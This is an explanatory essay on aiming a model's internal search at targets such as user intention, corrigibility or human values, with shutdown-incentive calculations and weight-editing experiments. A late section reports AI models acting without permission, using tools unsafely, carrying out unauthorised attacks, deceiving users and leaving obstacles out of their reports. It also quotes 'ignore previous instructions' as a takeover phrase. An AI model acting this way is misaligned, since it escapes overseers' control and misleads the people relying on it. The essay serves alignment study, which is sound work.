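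How much more a success with diamonds showed would depend on the method. A method that worked because engineers supplied the right answer at each split would carry over only to targets for which they know the right answers. Arbital compares two questions: whether a diamond made with carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, is really diamond, and whether a chimpanzee is a person. Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours, but they have smaller frontal cortexes and no capacity for human-like language. Knowing all the facts would not settle the second question, because answering it means deciding how much to care about chimpanzees.

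A language model can learn from a textbook that carbon-14 is carbon. It can also read a great deal about chimpanzees, but it will find that people disagree, and engineers who supplied an answer would be taking a side.

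## Does a search pursue every target it can represent equally well?

People can agree on what a diamond is more easily than on what a person is. But even if engineers found an exact concept of "diamond" in a model and connected its search to that concept, the system might still be bad at making diamonds. A beginner at chess knows exactly what checkmate is but still loses because they don't know which moves lead to it.

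Much of a planner's skill lies in shortcuts that narrow down which plans to consider. If a model learned its shortcuts while pursuing one goal, they may be of little use for another. Even if engineers made the same edit for every target, the system would then pursue some targets well and others badly.

### What a shortcut does

A warehouse robot has to reach a shelf 20 steps due east on a large empty floor divided into squares. It can step north, south, east or west. A planner that spreads outwards in every direction, like the one on the grid, searches about 800 squares before it reaches the shelf.

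A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard search algorithm, does far less work. It gives each square n a score:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of steps from the start to square n, and h(n) is a heuristic, an estimate of the number of steps still to go. A* always continues from the square with the lowest score. If the heuristic counts the steps from n to the shelf, every square on the straight line scores 20 and every other square scores at least 22, so the planner works through only the 21 squares on the line.

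Now suppose engineers change the goal to a different shelf, 20 steps west, but leave the heuristic unchanged. It still estimates the distance to the eastern shelf, so every step west raises the score by 2. The planner searches about 1,500 squares, most of them east of the robot, before it reaches the new shelf. That is nearly twice as many as it would search with no heuristic.

The planner has the correct goal and eventually finds the shortest route. On a warehouse floor, the wrong heuristic would delay it by a fraction of a second. In harder problems, the number of possible plans multiplies with every extra step, so a planner with the wrong heuristic might never finish.

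### A chess engine that has to keep its pawns

In the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Mark Xu argued that trained systems would have trouble pursuing new targets. His example was Stockfish, a strong chess program. Its search through possible moves could serve any goal, but its speed comes from specialised heuristics, such as ones that judge whether a move is likely to win. Those heuristics would no longer help if engineers set the search to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has.

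Taken literally, this target is trivial, because each player starts with eight pawns and can't gain any. But the argument works just as well for a target such as having as many pawns as possible after 60 moves:

| What the program has | Does it help to win? | Does it help to keep pawns? |
|---|---|---|
| The rules for legal moves | Yes | Yes |
| A procedure for looking ahead at possible replies | Yes | Yes |
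| An estimate of who is winning | Yes | A little |
| Tables of solved endgames | Yes | No |

The tables are the extreme case. They give the result of positions with only a few pieces left, and according to the chess website Lichess, they are generated by working backwards from checkmate or known wins. Suppose White has a king and a pawn against a lone king. White usually wins by pushing the pawn to the far end of the board, where it becomes a queen and leaves White with no pawns. A player who wanted to keep pawns would do better without the table.

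Engineers could use the same backwards method to build tables for the new goal, but they would have to start again, and each table depends on others. According to Lichess, an eight-piece table requires the tables for every seven-piece ending that a capture could lead to and every eight-piece ending that a promotion could lead to.

Xu thought that finding heuristics for a new goal would probably take "an entirely parallel learning process", and that even the existence of equally good ones is an extra assumption. A system with a concept of human values would therefore still need a lot of work before it could estimate an action's long-run effect on those values. Until then, it would lose to systems with more specialised methods.

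He also expected the difference to be large, and compared it to the difference between sorting a list by shuffling it at random and sorting it with quicksort, which repeatedly splits the list around one of its items. Sorting 20 names takes about 2.4 × 10^18 random shuffles on average, while quicksort takes about 70 comparisons.

But quicksort also supports the other side. It takes the ordering as an input, so the same program can sort the names alphabetically, by length or by their owners' ages, and it is equally fast each time. It is fast because in any ordering, if A comes before B and B comes before C, then A comes before C, so the program doesn't need to compare A with C. A method can therefore be specialised for a kind of problem without being specialised for one goal. How much a system loses when engineers change its target depends on whether its shortcuts still work for the new target,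 as quicksort's do, or only for the old one, as endgame tables do.

### Shortcuts that work for many goals

Rohin Shah made a related objection in the same thread. A model can't compare 10^100 plans if it only has time for 10^15 calculations. It might consider ten plans, or a million, and choose the best. But then most of the work would be coming up with the plans, and retargeting might change only how the model chooses between them.

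Suppose a delivery company's model proposes ten routes and a search picks the one with the highest score. The company trained the model for speed, so all ten routes are fast. If engineers set the search to save fuel, it will pick whichever of those ten uses the least. Even the best of ten randomly chosen routes would on average beat only about 91% of all possible routes on fuel use. Because the model proposes only fast routes, its best would probably do worse than that, and the search would never consider the slow route that uses the least fuel.

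Shah said that with A*, engineers would have to change the heuristic as well as the goal. He thought it was really unclear how they would do this, even if they knew exactly which goal they wanted.

Wentworth answered that a planner can generate its own heuristics by relaxing the problem, or ignoring some of its constraints. Ignoring a maze's walls, for example, gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a useful estimate of how far away it is. This method takes the goal as an input. The warehouse heuristic, for example, could count the steps to whichever shelf is the goal. If engineers give the heuristic the new shelf too, the planner goes back to working through 21 squares.

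Relaxation helps more with some targets than with others. It works badly when the constraint the planner ignores is what makes the problem hard. If a shelf is two steps away on the other side of a long wall, an estimate that ignores walls is 2 steps, even if the real route takes 100. Similarly, a search for a cancer treatment gets little guidance from a version of the problem that ignores harm to the patient, because fire also kills cancer cells.

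Wentworth also argued that heuristics tend to depend on the environment rather than the goal. Straight-line distance, for example, is useful for getting between any two points in a maze. He thought natural abstractions were probably like this too, and a good understanding of a gearbox helps both someone who wants to repair it and someone who wants to jam it. He also included instrumentally convergent subgoals, such as money, time and information, which help with almost any goal.

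These subgoals suit many targets, but not all. A system that is good at acquiring money and influence has an advantage in pursuing any target they help with, but much less of an advantage if its target is to leave things as they are.

Shah then described two systems that Wentworth might have in mind. In one, the AI formulates a problem and hands it to a search subroutine. In the other, the whole AI is a single A* search with one fixed goal. Shah saw no reason for the second system to have general heuristics, because training would favour any shortcut that served its only goal. Wentworth meant something like the first. Its subroutine constantly has to solve new problems, so it needs either a way to generate heuristics or a library of heuristics that work for many problems.

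But then Shah was unsure what engineers would retarget, since another part of the system decides which problems the subroutine gets. He wondered why training hadn't already replaced that part with "get reward" if engineers could replace it with a fixed goal without crippling the AI. Wentworth answered that engineers should fix only the outermost call to the search, which all the other calls serve. Shah agreed that his point about efficiency didn't clearly apply to such a system, but he still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training domains and to rely less on search.

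Even if recursion favours general shortcuts, training can still produce goal-specific ones as well, and a system with both would lose some of its skill when engineers changed its target.

### How much would the lost skill matter?

Another commenter told Xu that the most dangerous systems will be those that generalise well, so their abilities should carry over to new goals. After retargeting, they might pursue human values inefficiently "but well enough to save the day". Xu replied that people are general too, but are still much better at climbing mountains than at playing Go. He thought efficiency would matter even with moderate competition. He compared the gap to having only support vector machines, an older machine-learning method, when a competitor has the algorithm that trains modern neural networks, more than to a tenfold slowdown.

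The commenter expected less competition, because engineers with such good interpretability tools could probably retarget all the AIs that mattered. If they could, every system would have the same handicap. But a system that its developer left alone would keep all its shortcuts, and it's unclear how much of a lead they would give it.

Xu also pointed out that people build tools that do particular jobs better than they can, and he expected general AIs to do the same. An AI that makes computer chips would train specialised models to predict which designs will work. Training such tools is easy when someone can measure the result. An AI with a target that nobody can measure wouldn't know how to train tools for it, which is the same problem its engineers faced.

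Engineers could avoid some of the loss by setting the target early in training, so that the model learned its shortcuts while pursuing that target. Wentworth already expects them to do this for other reasons. Another commenter suggested reading the search's target from the model and, if it was wrong, restarting training with different settings. This would be expensive, but engineers might be able to see the target before a training run finished.

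Early retargeting also works better for some targets than others. Training improves shortcuts by rewarding results, so it works best for targets people can check, such as a given weight of diamond. If people can be fooled about whether a target has been achieved, as with real trees in a park, training would also improve the shortcuts for fooling them.

### Does a mind have a place for an ultimate goal?

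Wentworth's plan to change only the outermost call assumes that a mind has an outermost call. Shah asked him whether engineers could easily retarget an adult human if they could read and edit the person's brain, and said he expected not. Wentworth thought they basically could, but that the result would be quite different from a human, because most people act largely from habit and, if pressed, aren't sure what to aim their problem-solving at. The edited person would single-mindedly pursue one target and its subgoals.

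A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth's strategy post for that year, turned this into a harder test. Engineers have to edit a person so that he proves the Riemann hypothesis, prints the proof on all the planets in the galaxy, destroys all intelligent life there and then kills himself. The commenter thought this bizarre goal was definitely simpler than human values, so if a small edit could give a mind human values, a small edit should also be able to give it this goal.

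The commenter couldn't find one. Engineers might make the person feel good about plans that involve learning number theory. He might then get very interested in mathematics for a while, but he wouldn't go on to kill himself. They might plant a memory of a solemn promise to carry out the plan, but hardly anyone could keep such a promise for a lifetime against everything else they cared about. He might also realise that someone had tampered with his memory and decide that the promise didn't count.

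The commenter did think that, after a century of research, engineers might get someone to work on a mathematical problem for ten minutes, after which the person's usual habits, drives and principles would return. So they accepted that minds can generally aim a search at a temporary goal, but denied that this shows minds have "an ultimate goal slot". A company has something like one, because new instructions from the owner change what everyone works on, but a town doesn't, even though its residents make plans all the time. The commenter expected the first human-level AIs to be more like the town, with values spread through the whole system and no clean division between values and understanding.

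Another commenter defended retargeting by pointing out that people can imagine having completely different goals and ask themselves what they would do. Their plans for those goals aren't much worse than their plans for their own, so at least over short periods their planning ability doesn't depend much on their goals. An edit might start this kind of thinking and keep it from stopping. The commenter didn't expect a real edit to look much like this, but thought the comparison made retargeting more plausible.

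The first commenter replied with a fairer test. In it, a smart person is alone on an island for 50 years with plenty of supplies, and engineers have to get her to spend a significant part of that time on a hard problem in algebraic number theory. Sooner or later she will wonder why she is working on it. The engineers can't remove her ability to ask why, because solving a hard problem requires her to keep asking which questions are worth pursuing.

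They could give her false memories of people who will reward her for a solution. But if they could invent a reward scheme convincing enough to last 50 years, they could probably set up a real one instead of editing her. They could also make the problem fascinating to her, which might work for someone who was nearly fascinated already. The commenter thought a subtle change might get the mathematician Terence Tao to spend much more time on a famous problem. Doing this with an unfamiliar problem would be much harder, because interest in it depends on interest in related ideas that the person hasn't learned yet.

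After thinking about this for a few hours, the commenter became somewhat more optimistic. Long-term retargeting might make sense for well-defined research problems, if people could accept losing about nine-tenths of the effort. Repeated edits over the 50 years also seemed more promising than one edit at the start. Human values still seemed harder to target, partly because the edit would have to keep working however the AI developed afterwards.

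The island test is a fairer guide to AI than the galaxy test because it doesn't set the new goal against everything the person cares about. But a person's interests have formed over decades, while engineers could edit a model throughout its training. The part of the argument that seems most likely to carry over is that an edit has more to build on when the target is close to things the mind already pursues. Xu expects the same pattern for skills.

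### Experiments on small agents

Mini and colleagues could set only positions in the maze as targets for their maze-solving network, and not all of those. *Searching for Goals*, a blog post inspired by Wentworth's proposal, describes a similar attempt in a richer environment, Craftax. This is a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which players survive, fight monsters, gather materials and make tools. The game rewards increasingly complex achievements, and the researchers chose it because they thought it might encourage long-term planning that they could aim at different goals. They trained a network of about 5 million parameters for a billion steps of play.

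They first looked for a goal inside the network. They trained probes to predict, from the network's internal state, which of several likely goals the agent was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that used only the agent's view of the game, because the situation often makes it obvious what a player should do next. On its own, this is weak evidence against an internal goal, since an agent could represent its goal and still be predictable. But the researchers also tried to steer the agent with the directions the probes had learned, and it didn't start pursuing other goals.

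Changing the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, worked better. The researchers trained a copy of the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows, and penalised large changes to the weights. Then they transplanted only the most-changed weights into the original agent.

Between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights (0.01% to 1%) were enough for the original agent to do as well at the new task as the copy, on average over 1,000 games. This was true for tasks including killing cows, making torches and building bridges across water.

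The agent already had reason to do all of these tasks. The game rewards most of them the first time a player completes them, and the other two help with exploring. The researchers didn't find a common set of goal weights that they could aim at any target. Each goal seemed to have its own set, and it was unclear how to use the method for a goal the agent hadn't already learned.

They also thought the transplants had probably strengthened immediate reactions, such as going for coal when it is nearby, and hadn't changed the goal of a long-term plan. They concluded that the agent had at least partly retargetable reflexes but no retargetable long-term reasoning.

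The transplants also needed a lot of training. To find which weights to move, the researchers first had to train a copy on the new goal for 50 million steps, 5% as long as the original training. This is a small version of the parallel learning process that Xu expected, and it was fairly short, perhaps because the agent already knew how to do something close to each task. Training the copy also required people to be able to score the new goal before they could set it.

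There is better evidence of search in an agent that *Searching for Goals* mentions as related work. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024, 2025) and Bush and colleagues (2025) found that the agent had learned to plan far ahead by bidirectional search, which works forwards from the present situation and backwards from the goal until the two meet. Its environment makes retargeting infeasible, so the finding shows that training can produce a real search, but not that people can give that search a new target.

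*Searching for Goals* suggests that agents based on language models might not have the Craftax agent's limits, because they are trained on so much text that they may have learned goals about anything people would want to aim them at. This is a good reason to expect them to have the concepts, but a weaker reason to expect them to be equally skilled at pursuing every target, because people write much more about how to pursue some goals than others. For example, there are thousands of books on how to win at chess and hardly any on how to finish with the most pawns.

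## Can the target be what the user intends, or corrigibility?

People write about what they want, and about being misunderstood, far more often than about keeping pawns, so a model trained on their writing has plenty of text about intentions to learn from. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth guessed that "user intention" and "human mimicry" would be easier to express than "human values". He gave no reasons, but some are easy to think of.

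A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. If one character in a story asks another, "Do you know what time it is?", the reply is much more likely to be "Nearly six" than "Yes". To predict that, a model has to infer what the speaker wanted, because the question, taken literally, is yes-or-no. The same is true of emails that begin "Sorry, what I meant was" and of reviews by customers who are angry even though they got exactly what they ordered. One general concept of what a person wants should take less room in the network than a separate rule for each case.

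A commenter on one of Wentworth's yearly plans gave a reason that doesn't depend on human text. Someone giving an instruction compresses a problem from her own model of the world into a few words, and the AI has to work out what those words mean in its own, more detailed model. Any advanced agent faces a similar task when it turns a rough plan into exact steps, so it probably has machinery for this that engineers could reuse. Wentworth mostly accepted this, but said it left open how safe "do what I mean" would be as a target.

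However, the machinery a planner uses to unpack its own rough plans may not be built to interpret a person's instructions. The planner wrote those plans itself, using its own concepts, while the instructions come from a mind with different concepts.

Human mimicry looks even easier to express, since the model was trained to predict what people write, but it is less useful as a target. A search aimed at doing what a good engineer would do isn't directed at finding bridge designs she would have missed, and it will copy her mistakes. Someone also has to choose which engineer the search should imitate.

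### Whose intention?

The target has to combine a concept of intending with something that picks out one real person, because a model may represent many people's intentions. When it reads a novel with six characters, for example, it has to keep track of six people's aims. The quirky models of Mallen and colleagues give some reason to think that a network can represent one character's view separately, because their later layers sometimes tracked Bob's wrong answers instead of the truth. But Bob was a name in a prompt rather than a real person, and the layers tracked his answers, which are different from his aims.

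The user usually appears nowhere in the training data, so the engineer needs a description that identifies her. "The person typing", "the account holder" and "whoever wrote the text in the prompt" normally all refer to her. They refer to different people when a thief has her laptop, when her assistant types for her, or when she pastes in an email containing the sentence "Forward this to all your contacts". In the last case, a search aimed at the intentions of whoever wrote the text would forward the email.

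When a hospital licenses a system from its developer and lets patients use it, the developer, the hospital and a patient may want different things. Max Harms, an alignment researcher, separates the "principal", the person or group the AI ultimately answers to, from "users", whom the principal has told it to help. On his account, a system could refuse to help a user design a weapon because its principal told it to refuse, and would still take new orders from the principal. This distinction makes the target clearer, but somebody still has to tell the model who the principal is, and the model has to keep recognising the principal after its concepts change.

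### Which wish, and when?

Suppose the engineers have picked out the right person. On Monday she tells the system, "Book me the cheapest flight to Sydney on Friday." On Wednesday her meeting moves to the following week, but she doesn't mention it. Friday is also her son's birthday, which she has forgotten.

| Reading of her intention | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| Her literal words | Buy the lowest fare to any Sydney, including the one in Nova Scotia |
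| What she meant on Monday | Find a cheap flight to Australia that doesn't take three days |
| What she wants on Wednesday | Hold off, because the meeting has moved |
| What she would want if she remembered the birthday | Ask her about Saturday |

Depending on the context, people would call any of these her intention. A model that predicts people well may need all four, since she will act on the second today and regret ignoring the fourth next week. So someone who looks for "what the user intends" in the model could find several similar concepts and have to choose between them. The fourth has no natural stopping point, and if it is extended to everything she would want after enough thought, it becomes a target about her values.

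The choice of moment also affects which actions serve the target. If the target is the user's satisfaction on Friday, the search can succeed by booking a good flight or by persuading her that a bad one was a bargain. Fixing the target as what she wanted on Monday removes the incentive to persuade her, but also any incentive to respond when she changes her mind.

A forum commenter who favours instruction-following AI thought that targeting what the principal currently wants avoids this. Such an agent has no clear incentive to change those wants, and people nearly always want not to be manipulated. Another commenter replied that this assumes the hard part, aiming the system correctly, is already done. If the engineers had aimed it slightly wrong, manipulation might serve its actual goal.

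### Following instructions and checking

One way to avoid choosing among the four readings is to have the system check with the user, which the same commenter calls "do what I mean and check". The system interprets the instruction, describes its plan before any important action, and waits for a response. In the commenter's example, an AI asked to solve cancer proposes a gene drive (a genetic change engineered to spread through a population) that would painlessly eliminate humanity. The user says she wanted people to survive, and the AI looks for another plan.

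The system needs only a rough model of the user's wishes, because she can veto plans that don't match them. What one person wants right now is also easier to model than what everybody wants in the long run. But a veto works only on plans she understands, and some harmful plans may be harder to recognise than one that eliminates humanity.

The rules for combining instructions also cause trouble. Suppose a user says "never delete my files" in January and "clear out the old photos" in June. A system that gives priority to the earlier instruction can't be corrected by a later one. If later instructions always take priority, anyone who can show the system the words "ignore previous instructions" can take it over. A system that maximises the number of instructions it follows has a reason to get someone to send it trillions of easy ones. These are all ways of "following instructions". The commenter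 who raised them thought a capable system with the wrong version would behave well until it could stop people from changing it.

The supporter replied that the people in charge would have time to experiment while the system was still weak, and could ask it how it would handle such conflicts. The two eventually agreed that a system that is nearly right about instructions will help people fix the rest, but they disagreed about how close to right it has to be.

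A different commenter proposed a way to limit what a search does with a correct instruction. Start with the ways the world usually goes, then keep only those in which the instruction has been carried out:

P(world | the cup is full) = P(world and the cup is full) / P(the cup is full)

If the system aims for a typical member of this group, it fills the cup at the tap. A search that simply maximized the probability of a full cup might go much further, perhaps gathering the energy of a star to guard against every accident. Such worlds have almost no weight in the formula because no cup has ever been filled that way.

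The idea suits everyday requests better than new ones, because there is no usual way to cure a disease that nobody has cured. It also changes more than the target, since engineers would have to make the search prefer ordinary plans to better ones.

### The shutdown button

Checking helps only if the system keeps accepting the answers, which is the concern behind corrigibility. *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and three coauthors, defines a corrigible system as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as an attempt to correct it, even though most goals give a rational agent reasons to resist shutdown or changes to its preferences.

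They listed four requirements. The system should tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It should not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage. And it should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

A small calculation illustrates why these are hard to combine with an ordinary goal. A system gets 100 points for finishing its task, and there is a 10% chance that people will press its shutdown button first. Disabling, repairing or pressing the button itself costs the system 1 point. The engineers can choose how many points it gets for shutting down when someone presses the button:

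| Points for shutdown | If the button works | If the button is broken |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It disables the button (99 points, against 90 for leaving it alone) | It leaves it broken (100, against 89 for repairing it) |
| 100 | It leaves the button alone (100, against 99) | It leaves it broken (100, against 99) |
| 120 | It presses the button itself (119, against 102) | It repairs the button in order to press it (118, against 100) |

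Shutdown scores between 90 and about 101 stop the system from interfering with a working button, but the system starts repairing a broken one only above 102, so no single score gives both behaviours. Soares and his coauthors tried a more careful version, in which the shutdown score always makes up exactly for what the system would lose. This removed the incentive to interfere with the button, but left the system with no reason to keep the button working or to build the same behaviour into other systems.

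The four requirements don't look like one concept that search retargeting could use as a target. Written out, they refer to programmers, deception, repair, safety measures and the ability to correct, and any of these references could be wrong. The target would be short only if the model had a single concept from which all four requirements followed.

### What "anti-natural" could mean

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that corrigibility is "anti-natural", meaning that it conflicts with how an agent reasons when it plans towards outcomes. An AI can't fetch the coffee if someone has turned it off, and the same holds for nearly any other goal. So a capable planner will tend to find reasons to avoid shutdown, even if nobody built those reasons in.

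Readers have also taken the word to mean that even the simplest mathematical description of corrigibility is complicated. Something can fit the first sense without fitting this one. Holding your breath, for example, is easy to describe but goes against almost everything a body does. If corrigibility is like that, a model could have a compact concept of it and an engineer could select it, and trouble would come only when another goal competed with it. If corrigibility is instead complicated to describe, there may be no compact concept to select.

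MIRI argues that a system that defers to people because it is unsure what they want will stop deferring once it is sure enough. MIRI calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose the system loses 100 points for a wrong guess and 1 point for asking. With a 10% chance of being wrong, asking avoids an average loss of 10 points, so the system asks. Once it has watched people long enough to reduce that chance to 0.5%, asking avoids an average loss of only half a point, so it stops asking. By the same reasoning, it would come to see an attempt to shut it down as a likely mistake. If its model of people is wrong in a way that more watching can't reveal, it stops deferring while it still needs correction.

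Wentworth said in late 2022 that he had revisited MIRI's results and found them unimpressive. He thought researchers had tried a few hacks that didn't work and had found only one real barrier, fully updated deference. He took that barrier mostly as evidence that they had assumed the wrong form for the AI's goal. He didn't know the right form either, so the barrier remains until someone finds it.

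### Corrigibility as the only goal

Harms accepts that corrigibility conflicts with other goals, and proposes giving the AI no others. He describes a corrigible agent as one that cautiously reflects on itself as a flawed tool and focuses on empowering its principal to fix its flaws. If asked for coffee, it would confirm that the person wants it hot and black, check that the cup won't burn her and that nobody will mind, and then bring it. The Doom Debates podcast episode *AI Corrigibility Debate Max Harms vs Jeremy Gillen* opens with a simpler definition, in which a very powerful AI stays obedient to new instructions from humans. Harms's agent also looks for its own faults and reports them.

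Harms's first argument for corrigibility as the target is that it is a much simpler concept than human values, since obedience, caution, openness and willingness to shut down all follow from one idea. A learner with a complicated target tends to pick up rough substitutes for it, so training should be more likely to hit a simple one.

The second concerns near misses. An agent that is 60% devoted to paperclips and 40% to staples will protect both goals, because giving up either would mean fewer of the things it wants. Agents would protect most goals in this way. A mostly corrigible agent instead lets people change it, and if its principal wants it to be more corrigible, it helps. Harms compares this to a marble that lands near the bottom of a bowl and rolls the rest of the way. Wentworth wanted a target that fails gracefully in this way.

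The drawback is that such an agent has no ethics of its own. If its principal ordered a bioweapon, it would check repeatedly that she understood the consequences, then build it. Harms thinks misuse is probably the approach's greatest flaw, and relies on wise people controlling the agent.

His simplicity argument also applies less directly to retargeting than it seems to. A concept that people can explain in a paragraph may have a short description in a model, but "empower the principal to fix its flaws" contains several terms that could each correspond to more than one of the model's concepts. If the model's concept of empowering someone means giving her more money and influence, a search aimed at it would do something Harms didn't ask for.

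He has since found serious flaws in parts of the proposal, partly through conversations with Wentworth and Gillen. One was that a formula meant to make the idea precise could reward an AI for ruining the universe. If an AI is scored on how much difference a person's choice makes, for example, it can raise its score by improving the option she chooses or by making every other option terrible.

The marble picture also has problems. Two agents can behave almost identically and still be built very differently. Suppose some neural networks could behave almost like a perfectly corrigible agent, but none could be perfectly corrigible. No series of small corrections would then close the gap, because that would require replacing the network with another kind of system. People also have to notice a flaw before they can ask the agent to help fix it. One reader thought the advantage was real but weaker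 and less reliable than the picture suggests. Readers disagreed about whether Harms had turned corrigibility into an engineering problem or whether it still needed a theoretical breakthrough.

### Is there a simple formula underneath?

By the end of 2022, Wentworth was closer to corrigibility than his guess from that year might suggest. He was leaning towards a target that he said could be called either corrigibility or human values. Part of his reason was the same as Harms's, that the target leaves more room for error and lets people try again. He had previously expected an AI aimed at human values to be corrigible as well, since people want AI systems they can correct. A conversation with Yudkowsky convinced him that if people value corrigibility, anyone who wants to express human values has to solve the mathematics of corrigibility anyway.

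Wentworth also took up Yudkowsky's suggestion that corrigibility might have a compact core, one that would be the same whether humans, aliens or another AI were building the AI. His version starts with an AI that builds a second AI to help it. The two should work together as one optimizer that pursues the first one's goal, and whatever lets them do this probably has some of the properties of corrigibility. The target would then be for a human and an AI to act together as a single optimizer of the human's values. If that can be expressed in a short piece of mathematics, he argued, it should be much easier to check that engineers have found the right concept inside a model.

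A critic found the argument circular. The argument gives a model a reason to have the concept of corrigibility only if AIs would actually use corrigibility when they built other AIs. If they used something else, such as teaching the second AI their goals directly, a model wouldn't have many examples from which to learn the concept.

A short formula can leave out the meaning of a command, as one exchange in the same discussion illustrates. A commenter recommended training an AI interface with a reward for two quantities, the information that the user's command gives about the AI's action and the information that the action gives about the resulting change in the world. Wentworth imagined a screen where the user enters 1 to have the light on or 0 to have it off. The user enters 1, and the AI places a coin heads up. If 0 would have produced tails, one bit has passed from the command to the action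 and one bit from the action to the world. The total is two bits, the same score the AI would get for switching on the light.

The commenter had left out a third quantity, the information that passes from the world to the user's command. The person who had described the method to him said that this quantity was what made the responses intuitive. Including it may help when the user can see that the room is still dark and try again, but it would help less with effects she can't see. Rewarding information from the user also creates another danger, which Wentworth described. A powerful AI might desperately try to extract every bit it could from a person.

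In a 2025 post, Wentworth and Lorell approached the problem through subgoals. A baker who cares only about making one cake, and doesn't mind if the oven melts afterwards, finds that he has no cocoa. Getting cocoa becomes a subgoal, but he won't pursue it as ruthlessly as the cake, because wrecking the oven or spending the egg money on cocoa would spoil the other steps. If he turns out not to need cocoa, he drops the subgoal without resisting. They noticed how much this resembles corrigibility, and suggested an AI that treats every goal as a subgoal of something larger, with no final goal at the top.

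This may be the best candidate for a compact concept, because a search that calls itself on subproblems already needs some way to pursue one without ruining the others. But retargeting changes the outermost call, which isn't part of any larger plan. Engineers would have to make that call behave like an inner one and specify whose larger plan it serves. That choice matters because a getaway driver who keeps to the plan is cooperative only from the burglars' point of view. So even this version needs a pointer to particular people, just as "what the user intends" does.

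### Knowing the limits and keeping to them

Today's systems provide some evidence about whether a model that better understands people's wishes will pursue them. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes tests in which the model sometimes continued a project without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and did not accurately tell users what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model also deceived people more than its predecessor had. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation.

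Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the same model had improved in another way, becoming less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's name for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope against letting it push through obstacles. Harms predicts much the same conflict for a system that has a task and a duty to accept limits as separate goals, where greater persistence on the task makes it less likely to keep to the limits.

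The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had looked excellent on this point. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed substantial improvements in understanding user intent and described a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. On that test, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That result didn't carry over to simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Mint also reports that in those simulations GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through the software that other organisations rely on.

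These results don't show what went wrong inside GPT-6.1 Astra. It may have represented an action as outside its scope and taken it anyway, or its concept of the limit may have been wrong. Search retargeting is meant to fix the first kind of failure, in which the model has the right concept but doesn't pursue it. In the second case, aiming the search at the concept would make the system pursue the wrong limit more reliably. The inaccurate reports are slight evidence for the first, but a model can also misreport its work because it has lost track of what it did.

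GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, gives a cleaner case. OpenAI released it on 17 November 2026 and, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), said that its documents and spreadsheets follow users' directions more closely. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model and its sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. If the model had information about those obstacles, it didn't pass it on to the person who needed it. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its good results may be weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

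Training can evidently change these behaviours. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* describes a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI trained to stay within the targets a security researcher has authorised. This limit is much easier to specify than "what the user intends", because the researcher can list the permitted machines and nobody could write a complete list of what she would mind.

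## Can the target be human values?

A search aimed at human values would have to avoid whatever the user would mind and also take everyone else into account. Wentworth expected human values to be harder to express than user intention, but he hasn't ruled them out as a target. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he still plans to choose a target from the model's own concepts.

A commenter under the 2025 post thought the plan would fail for human values, because some concepts depend on how the mind that uses them is built. Love, humour and probably consciousness may come naturally to people but not to an AI. The commenter added that the way people's values change as they get smarter and reflect also seems to depend on how their minds are built, so an AI with today's value concepts wired into it would extend them differently than people would.

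Such concepts might be an exception because they depend on people. The reason for describing the gas in a box by its energy and volume has very little to do with the observer, but nobody can explain why a joke is funny without describing the people who laugh at it.

### Understanding love without feeling it

People are part of the world that an AI observes, and much of what a language model reads is about them. A widow's letters and the way she spends her Sundays both depend on how much she loved her husband. Either is fairly good evidence of that love, and someone who already knew how much she loved him would learn much less about her Sundays from the letters. So "how much she loved him" roughly meets the two conditions for a natural latent, even for an observer that has never loved anyone, just as a doctor who has never had a migraine still needs the concept of one.

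There is some evidence that models pick up ordinary moral judgements by learning to predict text. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) took models trained only on text prediction and ran an algorithm that looks for the most coherent set of answers by the model's own standards, without using human verdicts as training data. On two standard collections of moral questions, this method beat every baseline they tried, including chatbots. Further training on the resulting answers worked at least as well as training on human answers. The models' training text contained a great deal of human moral opinion, though, so the result shows that they absorbed it but doesn't show that they would have reached the same judgements without it.

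Consciousness is a harder case. A model can predict what people write about it by learning that they think other people are conscious, usually think dogs are, and disagree about crabs and computers. It can do this without representing whether crabs are in fact conscious.

A concept that is good enough for prediction may also not be good enough for a target. *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, a forum post, argues that an AI can't pursue human values just by keeping track of "quoted human concepts" and has to connect its own goals to the same structure. An anthropologist might predict exactly which stones a village treats as sacred without holding any stone sacred. A search aimed at "what the villagers call sacred" could succeed by changing what they call sacred, much as a search aimed at the park inspector's count could succeed with plastic trees. The inspector might eventually notice the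 plastic, but nothing about a stone could show the villagers that they were wrong to call it sacred.

### Familiar cases and new ones

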